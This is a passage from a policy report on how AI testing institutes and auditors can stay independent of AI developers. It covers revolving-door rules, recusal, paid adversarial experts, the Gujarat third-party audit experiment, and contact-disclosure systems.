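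The SEC provides the best check. Its staff were exempt from the ban until 2013, and a significant cluster of salaries just below the pay threshold appeared only afterwards. A quirk of the SEC's pay system would probably have produced a cluster before 2013 too. Employees who stayed below the threshold were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more likely to become lobbyists.

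Kalmenovitz and colleagues set out the choice in a simple model. Without uncertainty about future pay, the largest share of salary an official would give up to avoid the ban is:

share given up = (chance of an offer × appeal of the private job × loss from the ban) ÷ (discount rate − pay growth)

Suppose an official has a 5 percent chance each year of an outside offer, the private job is worth 1.5 times the public one, and the ban would reduce its value by 2.5 percent. If the official discounts future income at a rate 5 percentage points above pay growth, the answer is:

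0.05 × 1.5 × 0.025 ÷ 0.05 = 3.75 percent

On a salary of $172,400, that is about $6,500. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a weakness in any rule with a pay threshold. If a longer ban doubled the loss to 5 percent, the official would give up twice as much pay to avoid it, so a tougher rule gives more people a reason to keep their salaries below the threshold.

The study also found that after the ban reached the SEC, lawyers above the pay threshold, whose outside options had shrunk, brought more enforcement actions. This suggests that the prospect of a private job had made them more lenient, which is hard to reconcile with deHaan and colleagues' finding that some future defence lawyers had been tougher. Part of the increase could come from sorting, if lawyers who planned to leave kept their pay below the threshold and those who planned to stay let it rise above.

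A broader comparison is less convincing. Agencies with clusters issued 8.9 fewer rules than the others, and their rules required less paperwork. But the two groups of agencies do different work, and fewer rules can mean better regulation.

The estimated effect of changing the law is small. In the model, extending the one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of staff by 0.13 percent, while abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7 percent. The figures vary between versions of the study, and Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* puts the rise at almost 3 percent. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their pay below the threshold that triggers it, and partly because the ban still lets them advise a new employer behind the scenes. The results therefore provide little evidence about an outright job ban, which would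 affect AI evaluators much more.

### Utility commissioners and congressional staff

American states regulate electricity and other utilities through commissions, and some states restrict the jobs commissioners can take after leaving office. The economists Marc Law and Cheryl Long studied these laws in 2012 and found an effect that Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe as limited. It is hard to isolate the laws' effect by comparing states, because a state that passes one may already be worried about its commission or may be tightening other rules at the same time.

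Congress tightened its cooling-off rules in 2007, and its one-year contact ban covers staff who earn at least 75 percent of a member's salary. In 2014, the political scientists Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman found that the change had a significant effect on congressional staff. But Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, examined records of all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that after the change, staff kept their salaries below the threshold. These staff were more likely to become lobbyists and brought in more revenue when they started, according to PoliSciData's summary of research on the same threshold.

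Such sorting can make a ban look more effective than it is. Suppose 30 of the 100 staff above the threshold plan to become lobbyists, as do ten of the 100 below it. If ten of the 30 arrange to earn just under the threshold, the share of future lobbyists among staff above it falls from 30 percent to 22 percent, but the total is still 40. A researcher who looked only at staff above the threshold would wrongly conclude that the ban had deterred some of them from lobbying.

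If an AI institute's conflict-of-interest rules apply only above a certain salary, evaluators can avoid them by turning down a pay rise. The institute can prevent this by basing the rules on the work evaluators have done, such as whether they led a test of a developer's model, because that work is on record.

### Rishi Sunak's role at Anthropic

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak launched the institute that became AISI. He left office in July 2024. In October 2025 he became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, and he took a similar role at Microsoft. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules* (2025) require former ministers to seek advice on any job for two years after leaving office, and former Cabinet ministers normally wait at least three months before starting one. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) handled Sunak's application shortly before it closed.

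ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) found no sign that Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic was a reward for decisions he made in office. He had met the company once as prime minister, at a round table in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to it. ACOBA was more concerned about his influence and the information he held. It noted the intense lobbying over AI regulation and could not be sure that everything he knew was out of date, although he had left office 14 months earlier.

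It let him take the job under these conditions:

- He must not use privileged information from his time in office. This has no end date.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, use his government contacts to help it, or start any engagement with the government on its behalf.
- For the same two years, he must not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts with the government.
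- For the same two years, he may advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and must avoid matters that conflict with his time as prime minister.

Anthropic agreed in writing to keep Sunak's advisory role separate from lobbying. He said he would give his pay to charity, which removes most of his personal gain but not any advantage Anthropic gets from his advice.

The main conditions ran for two years from the former prime minister's last day in office, so they expired in July 2026, only about nine months after he started work. The ban on using privileged information still applies, and Parliament separately bans him from paid lobbying for as long as he is an MP. Counting from the last day in office is a reasonable way to limit the use of old information, but it works less well for limiting influence, because a former prime minister still knows many of the same officials after two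 years.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, records that he had already applied to join Anthropic in external affairs. Both letters concern what a company might gain after hiring someone. Neither man was a model tester, and neither letter is evidence that AISI went easy on Anthropic.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Cooling-off periods don't address people who hold a public post and a job at a developer at the same time, as Matt Clifford did. He had been the prime minister's AI adviser until 2025 and had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, since 2022. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic. He was to lead its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, and he intended to keep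 chairing ARIA.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. The committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) calls the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. Onwurah asked how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence, what assessment it had made before letting Clifford stay, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

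Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied for the government on 18 September. Officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's information was not to be used to Anthropic's advantage.

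McDonald let Clifford remain as chair until 6 November, under further conditions, while the department looked for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might disproportionately benefit the company, even indirectly through the wider AI sector, and ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts of interest.

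The reply answered the questions about process and information fairly fully. It did not say in general when a conflict becomes too serious for recusal, which was the most useful question for future cases. Recusal works well when a conflict affects only a few decisions. The chair of an agency that funds a lot of AI research would have to recuse himself often, and his colleagues would still know who employed him.

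ARIA also buys from Anthropic under a commercial licence, as it does from other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in those dealings and could not see them. No public evidence contradicts this or shows that ARIA favoured the company. But the public learned of the safeguards only after the appointment had caused a row. If the department had published them in August, Parliament could have judged them before Clifford started work.

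### What a ban would cost an institute

AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, often on fixed-term contracts. That is high for the British civil service, but developers can pay several times as much, including shares. Many people therefore join an institute for a couple of years because they believe in the work or want the experience, and expect to return to industry. A long cooling-off period would delay their return.

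If an evaluator earns £100,000 at an institute and could earn £300,000 at a developer, two years of public service already cost them £400,000 in lost pay. An unpaid one-year ban on joining a developer afterwards would cost another £300,000, and many candidates would refuse the post. The institute might then have to hire people whom developers don't want, which would make it more independent but worse at finding dangerous flaws.

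A regulator that bans all moves to and from industry might also lose some of its stricter staff. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior American regulators who moved between government and business enforced rules more strictly than those who didn't. This correlation among senior officials may not hold for testers, but it is a reason to be careful about a complete ban.

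Paying people to wait would reduce the damage. With six months' leave on full institute pay, the same evaluator would lose £100,000 by waiting, rather than £150,000 without pay. If ten evaluators a year left for developers, the leave would cost the institute £500,000, less than 1 percent of AISI's estimated budget. British rules already allow such payments, but only case by case, after the department has looked for other work the person could do and consulted the Cabinet Office. An evaluator deciding whether to join can't count on that, so a promise in the employment contract would be more useful.

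A developer could still cover the remaining loss with a joining bonus, but the wait would then make hiring more expensive, which is how restrictions on later employment discourage favours in Laffont and Tirole's model. The wait would also give the institute time to change its test questions before someone who knows them starts work at the company. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left the agency in the previous two years. Knowledge of a testing programme probably goes out of date sooner than that, so a six-month wait may provide much of the benefit.

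A contact ban is less restrictive than a ban on working for developers, and one lasting a year or two would deter few good candidates. It stops former evaluators from calling their old colleagues to dispute a finding. But it hardly changes the incentive to please a future employer, because a developer can still hire an evaluator to work on its safeguards and send someone else to talk to the institute.

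Recusal addresses conflicts of interest while evaluators are still making decisions. American ethics rules normally bar new officials for one year from specific matters involving a former employer, and an institute could apply the same rule to model tests. Recusal is hard to apply because there are so few companies. An evaluator who came from Google DeepMind and is discussing a job with Anthropic could test the models of only one of the three leading developers, OpenAI. If half of a four-person biology team had similar conflicts, the institute might have to choose between a conflicted tester and an inexperienced one. It could let the conflicted tester run experiments while a colleague with no ties to the developer judged how serious the results were.

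How well recusal works also depends on when the duty starts. Section 208 applies once job negotiations begin, but an evaluator may have been hoping for an offer for months before then. An institute could require staff to report a developer's first approach, even if they don't reply. No rule can make staff disclose that they hope for an offer, so recusal needs other safeguards alongside it, such as a second team that rechecks a sample of results.

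Shares are easier to deal with because the institute can see them. Someone who leaves a developer usually keeps their vested shares and loses any they have not worked long enough to vest. An evaluator who still holds shares could gain from a lenient report on their old company or a harsh one on a rival, so barring them only from testing the old company's models is not enough. Selling the shares removes both conflicts. If the developer is privately held, the evaluator may have to wait until the company permits a sale, and until then they should not test its models or its competitors'.

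Some Wall Street banks let staff who leave for government keep their unvested shares. A developer might do the same for staff who leave to become evaluators at a government institute, which would help the institute recruit. But if the shares kept vesting while the evaluator worked in government, the developer would in effect be paying one of its own examiners. An institute could accept a single cash payment, fixed before the evaluator starts work and unaffected by the company's later value, together with a period of recusal. It should refuse any arrangement that pays more if the developer does well.

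## Paying for independent and opposing expertise

Conflict-of-interest rules can remove a compromised evaluator from a test, but they don't provide a competent replacement, and somebody has to pay for one. A government can give the overseer more money for its own experts. It can fund adversarial expertise by paying competent outsiders to contest the industry's evidence. Or it can arrange for someone other than the inspected company to pay the inspectors.

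These arrangements deal with different weaknesses. An overseer with its own good experts depends less on companies for facts. Paid opponents are useful when the overseer would otherwise hear only from the industry. Changing who pays inspectors matters when they would otherwise go easy on a company to win repeat business.

### Bigger budgets for the institutes

CAISI, the American testing centre, has far less money than its job seems to require. In July 2026 it had an operating budget of $15 million but needed $84 million a year to carry out President Trump's AI action plan, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. ABC News later put the budget at $10 million. Either figure is less than a fifth of the estimated need. AISI's budget of roughly $80 million is close to that estimate.

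Britain's latest Budget also added £500 million, to be shared between tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and security for public services such as schools and hospitals, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement gives no figure for AISI's share, and protecting every school and hospital could easily take up most of the money.

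With a larger budget, CAISI could hire more people, buy computing power and run longer tests. Recruitment would still be hard, since less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government, as Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios. More staff would not give the centre a right to test unreleased models. New evaluators would also answer to the same officials, who could overrule a large staff as easily as a small one if they wanted a milder report.

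### A formal role for public-interest groups

*Tripartism* (1991), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, makes the classic argument for bringing outsiders into regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulation often works best when the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly and on good terms, because a company will admit a fault to an inspector it trusts to let it make repairs. But the same familiarity encourages capture and corruption. The usual remedies of limiting officials' discretion, making one agency responsible for several industries, and rotating staff also make cooperation harder.

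Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the close relationship between the regulator and the company and adding a third party to watch it. A public-interest group, such as an environmental organisation or a trade union, would see all the information the regulator sees and take part in its negotiations with the company. If the group thought the regulator had let a violation pass, it could sue or prosecute under the same law.

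A company could also try to capture the public-interest group. Ayres and Braithwaite answer partly that this costs more, since the company now has two guardians to win over. In the earlier example based on Laffont and Tirole's model, the company could offer one official at most 8 to hide a finding. If the group had the same evidence, the company would have to split that 8 between the two, and either could still expose the deal.

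Their main answer is competition. If the group grows too friendly with the company, a rival can campaign to take its seat, and this threat gives the group a reason to stay alert. This works only if rivals can tell that the group has become too close to the company, which is difficult when negotiations are confidential. It also requires several groups with enough expertise to do the job. AI has few such groups, and their staff often come from the same circles as the developers' safety teams.

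*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the two scholars' proposals, objects that they underestimate the subtle and varied influence of interest groups. Bertrand and colleagues found that American nonprofits' comments grew more like those of their corporate donors, which supports this objection. Even a group that takes no company's money can distort regulation, because if it raises funds by sounding alarms, it may have reason to oppose a sensible compromise.

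Ayres and Braithwaite themselves conclude that some forms of capture are desirable. Suppose an AI institute finds a way around a model's safeguards and gives the developer two weeks to repair it before publishing. Immediate publication could help criminals, though a suspicious outsider might see the delay as a favour to the developer. A group included in such decisions would need to recognise when a delay serves the public, and object if it stretches from two weeks to six months.

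### Advocates for utility and bank customers

American electricity regulation has used paid opponents for decades. When a utility wants to raise its prices, it files evidence about its costs and the return its shareholders need. In most states, a public office called a consumer advocate has lawyers and economists who represent customers in these cases. The advocate can demand the utility's documents, hire its own experts and cross-examine the utility's witnesses, so the state commission has two competent accounts to choose from.

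The best evidence suggests that this saves customers money. In 2014 the economists Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared rate decisions across states and over time. Where consumer advocates existed, commissions allowed utilities' shareholders a return just under half a percentage point lower, and set prices that favoured households over businesses. For a utility with $2 billion of shareholders' capital, a difference of 0.45 points would be worth:

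$2 billion × 0.0045 = $9 million a year

That is more than many advocates' offices cost to run. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, found that settlements negotiated by Florida's advocate accounted for most of the value of rate reductions in the state between 1976 and 2002.

These results don't prove that customers were better off overall. States may create advocates when voters are already angry about prices, and that anger could push rates down by itself. A return that is too low can also discourage a utility from maintaining its network. Researchers can at least measure the outcome in dollars, but they would have no comparable figure for an advocate who persuaded an AI institute to describe a danger more bluntly.

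California also pays private groups to take part. Under its intervenor compensation programme, a group can recover reasonable fees if it made a substantial contribution to the commission's decision and could not have taken part without significant financial hardship. The utility pays and recovers the cost from its customers. Requiring a substantial contribution ties the money to useful work, but the group must first pay lawyers and experts for months without knowing whether it will be reimbursed. The commission that the group has been arguing with also decides whether its contribution was substantial.

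The European Union supports a similar counterweight to the financial industry. In 2010 members of the European Parliament from several parties warned that nobody was effectively opposing the banks in debates over financial reform. Finance Watch opened in Brussels the following year to provide that opposition. A 2017 EU law provided up to €6 million through 2020, or about €1.6 million a year, to be shared by Finance Watch and Better Finance, an investors' group. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, estimated in 2014 that the financial industry spent more than €120 million a year on lobbying the EU.

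Finance Watch can't match that volume, but it doesn't have to answer every argument to be useful. A legislator who has heard from ten banks may learn a lot from one economist who can explain what the banks left out. Finance Watch's effect is hard to show because it argues about broad laws alongside many other groups and has no equivalent of a utility's rate case. EU grants also make it financially dependent on institutions it is supposed to criticise.

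An AI institute could adapt the utility model by paying a few security-cleared outsiders to argue against its draft reports. The developer already has a strong incentive to point out where a draft is too harsh, so the outsiders would look for places where it is too mild. The institute would have to answer them in writing.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on who should pay inspectors comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

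Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. A form of rotation also limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant.

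The plants still chose and paid their auditors, and nobody involved trusted the results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

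1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that one.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
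4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks.

To score accuracy, the researchers compared the two readings for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of repeat readings

They averaged these errors across pollutants and ranked the auditors. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

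Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated checks at plants under the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors had reported only 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found 59 percent over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance.

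The new system made a false report of compliance about 80 percent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from honest auditors choosing to join. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new system still placed 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks.

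Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average depends partly on a few plants that were extremely dirty under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest measures on plants slightly over the limit, but when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, so the reform mostly reduced extreme pollution rather than bringing plants into compliance.

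Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They add that the effects might fade over time, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

In the Gujarat experiment, every plant in the new system had a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and repeat checks from the start. The experiment therefore can't show whether inspectors become honest just because the inspected company stops paying them. Any one of the three changes might have caused most of the improvement, or they might have worked only together.

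The parts probably depended on each other. Without repeat checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings. With repeat checks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still have attracted business. With random assignment but no fixed fee, a plant could have pushed the price below the cost of taking measurements.

Separating the parts would have required a much larger experiment. Four parts that can each be on or off give 16 combinations. Four of these are impossible, because nobody can pay for accuracy without checking it. The other 12 would have left about 40 plants in each group:

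473 ÷ 12 ≈ 39

Only pay for accuracy has some separate evidence, because it started a year after the other parts. Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change at the start of the second year could explain the increase.

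The source of the money also limits what the Gujarat experiment shows. The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so plants under the new system did not pay for their audits, even indirectly. An industry levy might work just as well if companies couldn't influence how the money was spent, but the experiment did not include one.

### Auditors for frontier AI

Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors on terms closer to Gujarat's old system. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump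 called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

In December the companies promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor could start work before the client has written the standards to audit against.

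The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, which is closer to the Gujarat experiment. Developers who opted in would pay fees to fund the system.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat experiment | White House accord | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
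| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | The clearinghouse |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool raised for the study | The developer, by implication | Developers that opt in, through fees |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, in theory | Engineering colleges | The developer's board committee | The clearinghouse, with government oversight |

Under the accord, developers hire their auditors directly, which is normal. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently. Company-paid auditors can still find serious problems, especially if they have a reputation to protect and other clients to lose. The accord also put auditors in place much faster than Congress could have. But a developer that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different auditor the next year, and the published commitments don't require it to show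 the report to anyone outside the company.

Several laws and bills would also let developers choose their verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. A Connecticut law sets up a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers under such schemes. It recommends compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. That would give insurers a strong reason to examine ordinary risks closely. It would work less well for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the insurer, or for a new danger that insurers can't price from past claims.

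The clearinghouse would remove the auditor's need to please a particular client, but its fees are voluntary, so a developer that expected a harsh audit could decline to join or leave later. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting some government contracts to developers that take part. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure, and whoever controlled it would have power over every audit assignment.

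An independent non-profit could hold the money instead, as Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests. It would take advice from both industry and civil society and set minimum qualifications for assessors. This would make the auditors more independent of the White House, though developers might still gain influence if the non-profit relied on them to renew their contributions.

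Random assignment would also be weaker in AI than it was in Gujarat. The experiment there began with 42 audit firms, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well. If there were four qualified auditors and six developers, each auditor would soon be assigned to the same developers again, and might hope to sell them other services in the meantime. Banning auditors from doing other work for developers would help. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, so each assignment could cover two or three models.

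Repeat checks are the part of the Gujarat scheme that AI regulators could copy most easily. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on a saved copy of the model. The saved copy would stay the same between checks, whereas a plant's pollution could change between visits. The checkers would have to allow for chance, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They would find it easier to confirm a success rate than a judgement that the danger is acceptable.

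Even honest audits might not change much alone. The worst polluters in Gujarat cleaned up under a regulator that could cut off their electricity, but an AI developer whose auditor reports only to its own board faces no comparable penalty.

### What outsiders can contest without access

An outside expert who cannot test a model can still find mistakes in what a developer publishes about it. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all ten attempts at a dangerous task, and concludes that the model can't do it. If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. A statistician can ask how large p could be while still leaving a 5 percent chance of that result:

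(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 26 percent

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time. After 100 failures, the same calculation gives about 3 percent. Without access to the model, an outsider can still show that the developer's conclusion is too strong, or ask why it stopped at ten attempts.

Outsiders can also check whether the tasks were hard enough, whether the testers switched off the safeguards, and whether the developer has quietly relaxed a threshold it set for an earlier model. But they can't run the other 90 attempts until the model is on sale, and a failure then may mean only that the safeguards made the model refuse. They also can't tell whether the developer left its worst results out of the report.

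Most independent auditors can typically reach a model only through its public interface, as any paying customer can, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports. Free access saves evaluators money, but like AISI, they also need the right version of the model and enough time to test it.

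Utility advocates are effective partly because they can demand the company's documents, and Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to see everything the regulator sees. Without similar access, paid AI experts could dispute only the developer's summary of its own evidence. An institute could give cleared outsiders its existing test logs without asking the developer to hand over the model again. The confidentiality terms in its agreements with developers may forbid this, but neither the British nor the American government has published them.

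## Disclosure rules for regulators and companies

Anyone who wants to contest an institute's work, or check it for capture, needs documents. An institute could disclose its contacts with industry, its staff's conflicts of interest, the terms of its access agreements, its test results, and any changes it made at a developer's request. Governments have the most practice at disclosing contacts, but these disclosures probably reveal the least. A log can show when an evaluator spoke to Anthropic without showing whether Anthropic asked for anything. A record of changes made at developers' request would be much better evidence of influence, but no institute appears to publish one.

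### From a meeting to a public record

American law treats private conversations between officials and companies as a normal part of rulemaking. The Administrative Conference of the United States advises federal agencies on procedure. In 2014 it recommended that agencies not restrict private contacts before they propose a rule, because officials need the information and people speak more freely in private. After the proposal, it wants agencies to publish the date, place, participants and a written summary of each conversation. The company may write the summary, but the agency remains responsible for it. Some agencies have their own binding rules. The Surface Transportation Board's *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (2018) allows private contacts if the board discloses them.

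The White House keeps a separate record. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules before agencies issue them, and a 1993 executive order requires it to disclose outside contacts about those rules. Suppose the Commerce Department drafted a binding rule that gave developers three days to report an AI incident:

1. The department sends the draft to OIRA, which adds it to a public list of rules under review.
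2. A developer sees the listing and asks for a meeting. Outside parties initiate these meetings, as OIRA (2023) explains in guidance on the order.
3. OIRA invites the department's officials, and the developer tells everyone present that three days is too short.
4. OIRA posts the meeting's subject, date and participants online, as OIRA's *Regulatory Review Disclosure* describes.
5. The department issues the final rule with a ten-day limit and, as the order requires, identifies what changed during the review.

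A researcher could now see that the developer met OIRA and that the limit then grew longer, but the log entry would not include the developer's argument. The log may also be incomplete. The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, reviewed OIRA's online records and concluded that the office did not seem to follow its own disclosure policy.

In the European Union, lobbyists generally have to join the Transparency Register, a public database of their clients and spending, before meeting senior officials. The European Commission publishes the meetings of commissioners and their advisers. Since 2025 it has also published those of its managers, which raised the number of officials covered from about 400 to about 1,500.

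Every quarter, British departments publish a list of the outside organisations their ministers and most senior officials have met, and briefly state the purpose of each meeting. These lists can miss a lot. In 2020 the former prime minister David Cameron sent dozens of messages to ministers and officials on behalf of Greensill Capital, a finance company that employed him. The public learned about them from journalists the following year.

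None of these systems would reliably record a technical call in which a developer's engineer asks an evaluator to reconsider a finding.

| System | Whose contacts it covers | What the public sees | Would it record the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rulemaking | Officials working on a proposed rule | A summary, if the agency follows ACUS's advice | No, because a test report is not a rule |
| OIRA | OIRA's own staff | Subject, date and participants | No, because OIRA is not on the call |
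| European Commission | Commissioners, their advisers and managers | The meeting and its minutes | Only if a manager takes part |
| UK returns | Ministers and the most senior officials | The organisation and a brief purpose | No, because the evaluator is too junior |

Disclosure rules based on rank make sense for policy, which senior people decide, but in model testing a junior specialist may settle important wording. An institute would do better to log contacts by subject, recording any attempt to change a test plan, a finding or a publication date, regardless of the staff member's rank. It could leave out routine questions, such as those about a broken login, much as ACUS limits its advice to substantive matters.

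### Does disclosure change decisions?

No study with a comparison group appears to have tested whether publishing officials' meetings makes their decisions less favourable to industry. OIRA's log offers some discouraging evidence, because the meetings in which Haeder and Yackee found business lobbying to be effective were already public. Disclosure had not eliminated that influence, although it may have been greater without the log. *Greater Transparency Needed for Regulatory Review Meetings*, from the Project On Government Oversight, also found that the meetings skewed heavily toward regulated industries.

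Disclosure appears to move some lobbying elsewhere. After the Obama White House began publishing its visitor logs, The New York Times reported in 2010 that officials had met lobbyists hundreds of times at nearby coffee shops, which the logs didn't cover. The number of registered American lobbyists also fell after Congress tightened disclosure rules in 2007, but nobody knows how many of those who stopped registering kept lobbying.

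The evidence on conflicts of interest is better, and it suggests that disclosure alone may not be enough. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An institute that discloses that an evaluator used to work at Google DeepMind still needs to keep that evaluator off Google DeepMind's models.

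Publishing findings can change what companies do. From 2009 the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued press releases about penalties above a certain size. In a 2020 study, the economist Matthew Johnson compared the effects of penalties just above and just below that threshold, which should otherwise have been similar. A press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. OSHA would have needed about 210 more inspections to get the same improvement. Johnson studied companies' behaviour rather than OSHA's independence, but his results suggest how much influence over companies a regulator gives up when it keeps its findings private.

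### CAISSI's halt to public reports

By 5 May 2026 the American testing centre, then still called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had published only a few. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department that month removed a section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

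On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the reason was growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could keep testing and share its results inside the government.

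Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected before the end of the month. His letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd accepted the security concerns but argued that open findings help other researchers and discourage businesses from using unsafe Chinese models.

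The halt was partial. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, nine days after completing it. On 23 July it published joint results with AISI on another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a week after the model's launch. These reports left out some of what earlier ones had covered. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the centre no longer published results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. He also asked why the government had blocked reports and removed the documents about the agreements.

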